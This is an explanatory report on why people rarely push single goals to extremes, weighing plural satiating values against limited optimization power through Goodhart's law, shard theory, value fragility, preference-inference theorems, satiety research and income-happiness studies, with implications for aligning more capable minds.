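# Why people rarely push their goals to extremes: plural values or limited power to optimize

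## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most people want several things and pursue each of them only part of the way. A woman who values money, friends and rest might work full time and want a higher salary, but turn down weekend shifts, have dinner with friends most Fridays and sleep about eight hours a night. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about why people behave this way, and they draw opposite conclusions from it about how minds more capable than ours would behave.

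One explanation lies in her values. An eightieth hour of work in the week would earn her money she has little use for and make her miss a dinner she would enjoy. Her wish to earn is also much weaker at dinner with a friend than at her desk. If her wants fade as she meets them, compete with one another and depend on the situation, they will keep her life in balance, and they should continue to do so if she becomes much cleverer or richer. This plural-values reading is the optimistic one, because it makes imperfect, human-like values look fairly safe.

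The weak-optimization reading, which is the pessimist's, explains her balance by the limits on what she can do. She does not know how to turn extra hours into a fortune. She tires, she cannot switch off loneliness or the need for sleep, and she has compared at most a handful of the lives open to her. On this account, she stays balanced because she has several motives and is too weak to push any of them to its conclusion. With enough power, one of them might crowd out the rest. Both readings may be partly true of her. She may skip weekend shifts because she is fond of her friends, and fail to build a business empire because she would not know where to begin.

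In this report, moderation means not pursuing any one goal so far that a person sacrifices the other things she cares about. The term describes only behavior, whatever its cause. Someone who gambles away the family house is not moderate, but an ambitious person can be. For example, a surgeon who works sixty hours a week is moderate if she also keeps up her marriage and her health.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and optimization power

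A proxy stands in for what someone values and matches it in familiar cases, but not in all cases. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. A long program often takes more work than a short one. But once pay depends on length, programmers can earn more by writing needlessly long code, and line count becomes a worse guide to productivity.

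Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so a team that considers only height will pass over better players who are slightly shorter.

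El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how likely very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. Fears about powerful minds with slightly wrong goals mostly concern the strong form.

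People also chase proxies for what they want, and on one view they do so whenever they aren't making an effort to resist. A traveller who says she wants legroom might sort flights by price and book the cheapest, and a speaker whose listener snaps her fingers at every helpful remark might soon start talking to get the snaps. So we can't assume that moderation is universal, or that it is effortless where it does occur.

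Optimization power is how far an agent can move outcomes toward those it ranks highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits:

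optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a woman could spend a free year in 1,024 ways and ends up with the one she ranks fourth. A random draw would do at least as well 4 times in 1,024, or one time in 256, so she has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Getting her first choice would have taken 10 bits.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the measure exactly for most real problems. One reader objected that it does not capture intelligence alone, because wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. This breadth is useful for the question of moderation, since money and influence might unbalance a person as easily as cleverness could.

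The measure also requires a ranking of possible lives, and the two explanations differ on which life a person ranks highest. If plural values explain her moderation, she ranks a balanced life highest, and more optimization power would bring her closer to it. If the explanation is limited power, she ranks a lopsided life highest but has never come near it, so more power would move her toward that extreme.

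A capability gain can take several forms, and they need not have the same effect:

- More options searched: a tireless adviser lays out ten thousand possible careers for her, where she had thought of five.
- More time: she lives for centuries, or thinks a hundred times faster.
- More resources: she inherits a fortune, or comes to run a government.
- Self-modification: she takes a drug that permanently removes her need for company.

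An heiress gains new means but, at first, keeps the same motives. Self-modification acts on the motives themselves, so it could remove the variety of values that, on the plural-values reading, keeps people from pushing one goal to an extreme. Even if that variety restrains people who become rich, it may not restrain those who can modify themselves.

### Shard theory

The plural-values reading owes much of its present form to shard theory, an account of how people come to have values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in their September 2022 essay "The shard theory of human values". The essay is part of *Shard Theory*, a series that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began that July with a post whose title described humans as "an untapped wealth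 of evidence about alignment".

Shard theory starts from reinforcement, in which reward makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, illustrates this with a friend's smile. A person tells a joke and the friend smiles, which activates the person's reward circuitry. The brain then assigns credit by strengthening and generalizing the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell the joke. This creates an influence on the person's later choices that favours the friendship in situations where it is relevant.

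Pope and Turner use the term "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. Over a lifetime, a person acquires many shards through different rewards in different settings. In shard theory, a value is a shard. It need not be a principle the person could state or a score she applies to every possible state of the world.

So people do not, in general, value reward itself. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values". He also argued that people value many different things and care less about each further copy of the same thing, so no simple pattern repeated across the universe would fully satisfy them. For example, even if a single function could capture all of a person's preferences, it would not be money maximization, because people do not want to turn the entire planet into money. He did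 not claim that this kind of learning produces good people, pointing out that some humans are evil and that a theory that ruled them out would be wrong about humans.

Even people who like shard theory regard it as far from established. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, written in a training programme for alignment researchers, gives the theory less than even odds of succeeding and says it lacks a good explanation of how people get better, with age, at learning from their mistakes. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. This omission matters here because a value that is active in every situation is more likely to dominate a person's life than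 one that is active in only a few.

The overview describes shards as the form that a utility function (a consistent ordering of all possible worlds) takes in an agent with limited powers. If a person's shards negotiated perfectly, she would act much as if she were maximizing one blended function. Even if the theory were true, the existence of shards would not settle whether that blend would still leave room for everything she now cares about.

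### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. In his best-known illustration, a mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. He suggested that it would find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that has all the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without having helped anyone.

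Yudkowsky claimed that human value has more than one piece whose loss alone would ruin the outcome. He did not say this of every piece, so the claim is narrower than its title might suggest. He gave the claim without trying to prove it in the essay, and estimated that a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog where the essay appeared.

Value fragility is roughly the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimization. The claim depends heavily on the optimization being extreme. A person with ordinary abilities who never got bored would probably eat the same lunch every day and be dull company. The same lack of boredom could cause a catastrophe only in a mind powerful enough to remake the universe.

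*On the fragility of values*, a reply to this line of thought, argues that human values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the danger lies in the initial definition, which may omit a whole term such as boredom. Suppose a mind maximizes U + W, where U is a complete statement of human values and W is some alien addition that can vary by at most one unit. The mind will never give up more than one unit of U for the sake of W, because the loss would exceed any possible gain. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the resulting world will be good. One reader added that something left out of the goal may still appear in the world, just as the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody sets out to maximize it.

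The algebra is correct, but it covers only small additions to a complete list. It is reassuring about a particular mind only if the mistakes in that mind's values resemble W rather than the missing term.

### Why the dispute turns on people

A mother's idea of what is good for her son, learned from years of living with him, closely but never exactly matches what he wants. In the terms above, it is a proxy. If small discrepancies ruin everything once a strong enough mind optimizes, then a mother who became powerful enough would be a danger to her son, however much she loved him. The theoretical argument for fragility is not limited to machines. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe about their own families and take that as a reason to doubt the argument. Others reply that no mother has ever had that kind of power, so nobody can know.

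This is why the cause of ordinary moderation matters well beyond psychology. The overview of shard theory called humans "the only extant example" of generally intelligent agents trained by reinforcement, and they still have by far the longest record. If the plural-values reading is correct, billions of people with imperfect, learned values have left room for other people and other goals, for reasons that could also apply to a stronger mind with similarly constructed values. If the weak-optimization reading is correct, the human record covers only how such values behave in weak minds and is little evidence of how they would behave in a stronger one.

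Some of the restraint may also come from outside the person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures. People live under such constraints, and the two readings explain their effect differently. If an accountant is honest only because she fears losing her licence, she is restrained by a limit on what she can get away with, and that limit would loosen as her power grew. If she would be ashamed to cheat even when nobody could catch her, the norm has become one of her own values and may last.

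## Why present behaviour fits both readings

Suppose two colleagues, Agent A and Agent B, each save about $670,000 over their working lives, and neither lets work crowd out family or sleep. A has most of the money she could ever want, which fits the plural-values reading. B would like far more, but each further dollar takes her more effort than the last, which fits the weak-optimization reading. Nobody could tell which was which by looking at their bank statements or diaries. A small model shows how closely their behaviour can match and what would make it differ.

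### Two agents who make the same choice

Let x be the amount a person saves, in millions of dollars. Saving it takes x²/(2k) units of effort, which includes tiredness, missed dinners and whatever else she gives up for the money. Here k is her capability, meaning her resources and the options she has searched. Because effort grows with the square of x, the second half-million takes three times as much effort as the first. A higher k reduces the effort needed for any sum, so saving the same amount takes a hundredth as much effort at k = 100 as at k = 1.

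Agent A wants only a limited amount of money. She values savings of x million dollars at 2x − x², which rises steeply at first, then flattens out and peaks at one million dollars. Agent B always wants more and values the same savings at (2/3)x, so her tenth million is worth as much to her as her first.

Each agent picks the amount that maximizes value minus the cost of effort. At that amount, the value of one more dollar equals its cost in effort, so the slope of value minus cost is zero.

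For agent A, value minus cost is 2x − x² − x²/(2k):

- Setting the slope to zero gives 2 − 2x − x/k = 0.
- Collecting the terms in x gives x(2 + 1/k) = 2.
- Multiplying both sides by k and dividing gives x = 2k/(2k + 1).

For agent B, value minus cost is (2/3)x − x²/(2k):

- Setting the slope to zero gives 2/3 − x/k = 0.
- Multiplying by k gives x = 2k/3.

At k = 1, both formulas give two thirds of a million dollars. At that amount, A's next dollar is worth 2 − 2(2/3) = 2/3 on the model's scale, the same as B's, which is worth 2/3 at any amount. Their choices show how much each of them values a little more money, but not how much either would value a fortune.

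| Capability k | A saves ($ million) | B saves ($ million) | A's effort cost | B's effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 6.67 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 66.7 | 0.005 | 22.2 |

A never saves more than a million, however capable she becomes, while B's savings have no upper limit. At k = 100, A hardly needs to work, but B puts in a hundred times as much effort as she did at k = 1. If effort means missing dinners, B is no longer moderate, and A has more free evenings than before.

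The two readings therefore predict the same behaviour now but different behaviour as k rises, so no number of observations of people at k = 1 can separate them. For that, we need evidence from cases where capability varies, or evidence about what goes on inside a person when she chooses.

### What a change in capability can reveal

In the model, even a modest change in capability, k, is enough to tell A and B apart if we know its size. When k doubles, A's savings rise by a fifth and B's double. But an observer who doesn't know how much k changed can still confuse them. Suppose a woman's savings rise from $670,000 to $800,000. She could be A with k doubled or B with k up by only 20%, since 2(1.2)/3 is also 0.8 (in millions of dollars). To tell which, we need a measure of her capability that doesn't come from her savings.

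AI researchers face the same difficulty when they measure *goal-directedness*, or how strongly a system aims at a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that measures based on behaviour can fail to distinguish aiming at a goal from having the capacity to reach it. As a partial remedy, it describes estimating a system's capabilities in controlled settings and then working out the best behaviour those capabilities allow. For the two colleagues, this would mean measuring k separately. That would help once k had changed, but at k = 1 both are already doing as well as they can by their own values.

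*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows how a change in difficulty can help distinguish what an agent wants from limits on its ability to search. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when it can easily find both. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out without getting longer, the agent settles for the blue one. The agent's preferences can't explain the switch, because only the search problem has changed.

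They also fitted their model to human chess games. The model's estimate of how much players searched rose with their ratings and with the time they had for each move. It predicted moves only slightly better than a rival model (44.2% correct, against 43.8%) when both took account of players' ratings. More importantly, the model assumes that every player wants to win. That assumption is safe in chess, but the two readings differ on what people want from their lives.

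Behaviour observed over a limited range also may not show what an agent would do outside it. Imagine an agent C who values money just as B does up to $10 million and has no use for any more. She makes the same choices as B until k reaches 15, then stops at $10 million however capable she becomes. Someone who had observed her only at lower levels of capability could not tell her from B. Likewise, A might start to want more money again at sums she has never been near, for instance where money starts to buy political power.

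Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that a similar gap can remain even when we know an agent's goal and it always makes the best choice given its beliefs. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect ordinary patients. Its users now want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two different accounts of how the disease works fit everything the system has observed, but they imply that different treatments are best for these patients. We don't know which account the system has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

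Bellot and colleagues also give a condition for ruling out a choice in the new setting. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old data. Their theorem concerns idealized agents, so it applies to people only by analogy. The analogy suggests that it would be hard to rule out choices by people who had far greater means or could change their own motives, because people with a hundred times the usual means are rare, and there are no records of anyone who could freely rewrite her own motives.

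### The result of Armstrong and Mindermann

The two-agent model makes the observer's task easier by assuming that both agents choose perfectly, given their effort costs, so only their values are in doubt. With real people, we also don't know how well they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much harder this makes it to infer their values.

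A person can be modelled as a goal and a planner. The goal assigns a score to each action in each situation. The planner turns the goal into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Together they produce a policy, which is a full account of what the person does in every situation. An observer knows the policy and wants to recover the goal and planner that produced it.

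Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever goal it is given. That planner fits a person's behaviour whether the goal is wealth, friendship or the extinction of songbirds.

The woman from the introduction who turns down weekend shifts may want a balanced life and be good at getting one, or she may want as much money as possible and be bad at getting it. Her behaviour also fits the claim that she wants to be poor and lonely but always fails to achieve this.

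An agent's goal is harder to infer when we don't know how the agent plans. If we know that A and B both plan perfectly, we can tell them apart by watching them at k = 2. If we don't know how they plan, an agent who still saves only $995,000 at k = 100 might be B with a planner that fails whenever a fortune is within reach. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both the planner and the policy could deduce the goal. That deduction requires a policy that covers more than one level of capability, because at k = 1 A and B have the same planner and make the same choice despite having different goals.

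We can still predict behaviour despite the theorem. If we had seen what a person does at every level of capability, we would know whether she stays moderate without having to name her goal. We need the goal to extrapolate to powers that nobody has yet had, or to help her get what she wants. For the second case, Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that a helper with no idea of the goal could do at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome.

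### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, may not identify the true pair of goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones.

Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can be turned into her policy with a few extra symbols, by applying the planner to the goal. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But it takes only a few extra symbols to build each of these pairs from the policy:

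- She has no goal at all, and her planner simply carries out the policy.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what the policy prescribes, and she plans perfectly for it.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and she always picks the worst action for that goal.

All three pairs are within a few symbols of the length of the shortest possible pair. The argument assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short, because a contrived language could make any chosen pair look simple. Occam's razor still fails if we add a penalty for slow programs, because the pair with no goal runs about as fast as the policy.

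The same method produces a reversed version of every sensible pair of goal and planner. If we flip the sign of the woman's true goal and give her a planner that flips it back before acting, her behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. So we can't use simplicity to determine even whether she likes her friends or hates them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex to show that Occam's razor would favour the absurd pairs. They argue for this but do not prove it. A sensible pair must specify which of a person's acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgments of what is rational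 also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour, despite a very long search.

One critic of this step objected that these considerations show only that the sensible pair is complex, while the argument works only if the pair is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people really do act by applying a planner to a goal, that shortest program might contain the true goal and planner, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer because they would have to include that program. The critic added that the same reasoning would undermine physics, since one could describe the universe with a single law that lists every event in order, yet physicists still trust simple laws. Defenders of the result reply that a sensible pair contains information about mistakes that the behaviour alone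 does not, and that the reversed twin is a problem whichever side is right about the rest.

The critic is right that the complexity of the sensible pair is an open question, but the choice between A and B does not depend on the answer. Both are sensible pairs with the same planner, and their value formulas are about equally long. B's is slightly shorter, but it would be odd to conclude from this that people secretly want unlimited money.

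### Assumptions that would break the tie

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that she enjoys losing sleep over deadlines she misses. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone.

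Shah and colleagues tested different assumptions for a program that had to learn both the goals of simulated agents and how they planned. The agents moved around small grids, and some were short-sighted or overconfident. The version that assumed only that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks predicted moves best, but pursuing the goals it inferred would have earned, on average, 2.6% of the available reward. That figure rose to 86% when the program started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational, and to about 90% when it was instead given the goals for some tasks. These were toy problems, but they show that a program can predict behaviour well and still be almost entirely wrong about the goal behind it.

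Each of the successful assumptions decides the dispute about moderation in advance. If we assume that people come close to the best life they could possibly have, their balanced lives must be what they want, as the plural-values reading holds. If we assume instead that their goal is unlimited wealth or status, their balanced lives must be failures, as the weak-optimization reading holds. A milder assumption, that people do roughly as well as their means allow, favours neither reading, so we still can't tell A from B at k = 1.

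Any model of human planning will also be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They study how far a small error in the model distorts the goal inferred from behaviour, and report earlier experiments in which wrong models of planning led to large errors and more accurate models reduced them. So better models of planning should help, even if they never remove the ambiguity altogether.

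Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret. If B says that she has enough money, she may be mistaken about herself or just being polite. We can learn from her answer only if we assume that she is honest and knows what she wants at least some of the time. That assumption is usually reasonable when we ask about her present life, but much less so when we ask what she would do with a hundred times her present power, which she has never had.

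Looking inside the agent is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposite, but they lead to the same call. If we could read her reasoning, we would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

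For a human Alice, we would first have to learn which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Researchers can inspect AI systems more directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, assesses an agent's actions against both its internal beliefs and the facts. Equivalent evidence about people would show whether a want weakens as they satisfy it or stays strong while they lack the means to act on it.

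### What the model leaves out

The model treats a value as a quantity to maximize, which shard theory disputes. It also gives each agent only one want, although both causes of moderation can operate in the same person. For example, someone's appetite for food may have a limit while her appetite for status does not.

The model's effort cost also mixes limited capability with competing values. If B's effort consists mostly of missing dinners with people she loves, part of what the model counts as limited capability is a competing value. A higher wage would let her miss fewer dinners for each million she saves, but she would care about each dinner as much as before. And k does not cover self-modification, which could turn A's value formula into B's.

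The table below therefore covers more than the two agents. For each proposed cause of moderation, it lists the behaviour expected as capability rises and the capability gain that would best test that cause.

| Cause of moderation | Reading it supports | Prediction as capability rises | Gain that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants that satiate | Plural values | She pursues the goal up to a ceiling, and her effort falls (agent A) | Resources |
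| Values that compete | Plural values | She spends the gain on several goals, and none crowds out the rest while the others keep their pull | Resources or time |
| Motives that depend on the situation | Plural values | The goal stays weak outside its usual settings, unless her new powers keep her in those settings | Options searched, especially unfamiliar ones |
| Limited search | Weak optimization | She moves toward an extreme once she finds options she had overlooked | Options searched |
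| Limited time, energy and money | Weak optimization | She pursues the goal further with every gain, and her effort rises (agent B) | Resources or time |
| Inability to change her own motives | Weak optimization | Little changes until she can edit herself, and then she may remove the motives that held her back | Self-modification |
| Fear of punishment by others | Weak optimization | Her restraint fades once nobody can punish her | Resources, especially power over others |

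## Wants that switch off when they are met

A thirsty woman badly wants a glass of water, enjoys a second one less, and would rather not drink a sixth. If most human wants worked like thirst, people would resemble agent A, who stops at a million dollars however easily she could earn more, and a large gain in resources would only make them easier to satisfy. Some wants clearly do satiate, meaning that they weaken as a person meets them, but satiation is much harder to find in the desire for money. Even a want that satiates can push a powerful agent to extremes if the agent tries to make certain of having enough.

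### How a reward becomes a cost

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a precise account of satiation. Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin calculate the size of a reward from the state of the body, whereas most theories of reinforcement learning take it as given.

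Each regulated quantity has a set point, h*, which is its ideal level, and a current level, h. The drive, D, measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance, and the theory matches the main patterns in animal behaviour when n > m > 1. The reward for eating, drinking or anything else is the fall in drive that it causes:

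reward = D before − D after

Suppose only hunger matters, n = 4 and m = 2, so the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A woman's energy level is 3, her set point is 10, and each plate of rice adds 4.

| Plate | Energy level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 → 7 | 49 → 9 | 40 |
| Second | 7 → 11 | 9 → 1 | 8 |
| Third | 11 → 15 | 1 → 25 | −24 |

The plates of rice are identical, but the second is worth a fifth as much to her as the first, and the third leaves her worse off. She would stop at two plates even if she owned a warehouse of rice. Smaller helpings would let her stop exactly at her set point of 10, so more control over her food would bring her closer to that point, not past it.

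Other unmet needs can make food worth less to her. If she were also 7 units short of water, the first plate would be worth about 19 instead of 40, because most of her discomfort would remain after she ate. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, which fits this pattern.

The negative reward beyond the set point is still a prediction. Keramati and Gutkin list it among the tests that could distinguish their theory from older ones, in which reward grows in proportion to the size of the meal.

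Their theory also has a weakness. An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal was worth, so it uses taste and smell as a proxy for the benefit. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Animals will also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward of foods rich in fat, sugar or salt. T is the same however full the animal is. If T is 30, the third plate in the example is worth 6 instead of −24, so the woman eats it. A fourth would be worth −26, so she still stops, but later than she would with plainer food. People who can search more options can design foods like this, so this gain in capability makes satiation less reliable.

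### Appetite and variety

The pleasure people take in food falls as they eat. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an experiment in which Michel Cabanac asked fasting participants to rate the scent of orange syrup repeatedly over an hour. They kept finding it pleasant, but when the same people drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings fell steeply.

Much of this effect is specific to the food a person has just eaten. Researchers call this sensory-specific satiety. Edmund Rolls discovered it while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate hunger. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the neuron had stopped responding to a sweet taste after the monkey ate its fill. Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, and the neuron responded strongly to the sight of it. *Sensory specific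 satiety* reports that the effect also occurs in patients with amnesia, so it doesn't depend on remembering the meal.

This mechanism keeps people from living on one food. It fits Quintin Pope's claim that people care less about each additional copy of the same thing. But it also means that people regain their appetite when the food changes. *Sensory specific satiety* describes an experiment in which people ate 60% more when a meal had four courses than when it had one. Someone with far more options could keep switching to new foods, so no single food would dominate her diet, but she might eat more in total.

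It is less clear how much sensory-specific satiety limits what people eat over months or years. *Savoring Satiety* reports that less varied diets had inconclusive effects on long-term weight loss, and that most studies found no difference in this kind of satiety between people with and without obesity.

Other goals may have no set point. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, gives money and guarantees against future risks as examples. He separates them from needs such as food, where an excess harms what the person was pursuing. Eating too much harms the body, but it's hard to see how having too much money would defeat the purpose of having it.

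### Working for chocolate that nobody eats

It is hard to tell in ordinary life whether people earn more than they want. A rich banker who works late may love her job, fear illness or hope to leave money to her children. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment that removed such reasons.

For five minutes, each participant sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. They could press a key to interrupt the music with a noise like wood being sawed, and after a certain number of noises they earned a chocolate. For the next five minutes they could eat their chocolates but not earn any more, and they had to leave behind whatever they didn't eat. Participants knew all this in advance, and the experimenters told them their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible.

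High earners had to hear 20 noises to earn each chocolate, and low earners had to hear 120. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that, on average, high earners earned 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. HuffPost reported that the high earners had predicted they would eat 3.75, so they hadn't misjudged their appetites by much.

The averages imply that the high earners listened to about 215 noises and the low earners to about 300. Hune-Brown, in *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy*, writes that the two groups listened to about the same number, which is roughly true. If everyone had worked for four chocolates, the figures would have been 80 and 480. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people worked until they were tired, not until they had enough, and they call this mindless accumulation.

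The participants' appetite for chocolate was limited, and they stopped eating after about four. But they earned more than they wanted to eat, perhaps because people don't feel full while they are still working. So a want that can be satisfied doesn't automatically limit the effort people put into supplying it. When chocolates became six times easier to earn, people mostly wasted the gain. They stopped earning because of fatigue, the kind of limit central to the weak-optimization reading.

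A second experiment favours the plural-values reading. Participants earned jokes, which then appeared on a screen within a three-minute window, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average. People who started straight away earned 11.3, while those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier. In another version, some participants learned on reaching 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. They listened to fewer noises and rated themselves happier than those without a limit, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

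Poor optimization made these people less moderate, because they overshot a target they would have endorsed. Thinking briefly about it brought them back to that target. Greater earning power and better thinking are both gains in capability, but here earning power led to excess and thinking reduced it.

Hsee and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was highly artificial. In a blog post, Bownds (2013) quotes their explanation that they put control ahead of realism, much as economists do when they study generosity with simple games between strangers. An experiment with five minutes of sawing noises can't show whether a lawyer would cut her hours if someone asked her what the money was for. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the results might apply to real life but that his team did not claim they did.

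### Income and happiness

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, which looked like satiation. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported no plateau. He asked 33,391 employed adults, through prompts on their phones, how they felt, typically three times a day for several weeks. Their average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income to well beyond $200,000.

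Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the two slopes were nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.21. Among the happiest people, the slope became steeper above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had overstated the plateau because their yes-or-no questions could not separate fairly happy people from very happy ones.

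Even the plateau among unhappy people may not be satiation. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the miseries left above $100,000, such as bereavement and depression, may be ones that money can't relieve. A widower who gets nothing from a pay rise still wants something that money can't buy.

The pattern seems to continue among the very rich. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared his large sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other 2,129. Knowledge at Wharton reports that life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest.

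None of these comparisons shows that money causes happiness. The link is also weak in the phone data, where the correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09 and median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Happiness also doesn't directly measure wanting. The high earners in the chocolate experiment kept working for rewards that brought them no benefit, and a contented person might turn down money that would make her slightly happier. Still, these surveys fit poorly with the idea that people stop wanting more money once their income is comfortable.

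### Falling returns that never reach zero

A straight line against the logarithm of income means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, so each dollar in the second range adds half as much. If the pattern held at $10 million, an extra dollar there would add a hundredth as much happiness as it does at $100,000. It would still add some, unlike the third plate of rice, which makes the eater worse off.

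Such falling returns lead to different behaviour from satiation when capability rises, though people often treat them as a form of it. Suppose a third colleague, agent D, values savings of x million dollars at (4/9) ln x, minus the same x²/(2k) for effort. Her next dollar is worth the effort until 4/(9x) = x/k, so she stops at x = (2/3)√k.

At k = 1 she saves two thirds of a million dollars, like A and B. At k = 100 she saves $6.7 million, and her savings keep growing with k without limit. But her effort stays at 2/9, or about 0.22, whatever k is, so she misses no more dinners as k rises. She is therefore moderate in the sense that matters here, even though she never has enough.

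American working hours look more like D's than A's. *Chicago Booth Review* notes that output per hour rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell by less than 10%, from 1,963 hours to 1,790. This is only suggestive, because employers and customs also set working hours, but it is hard to reconcile with people working only until they have earned a fixed amount.

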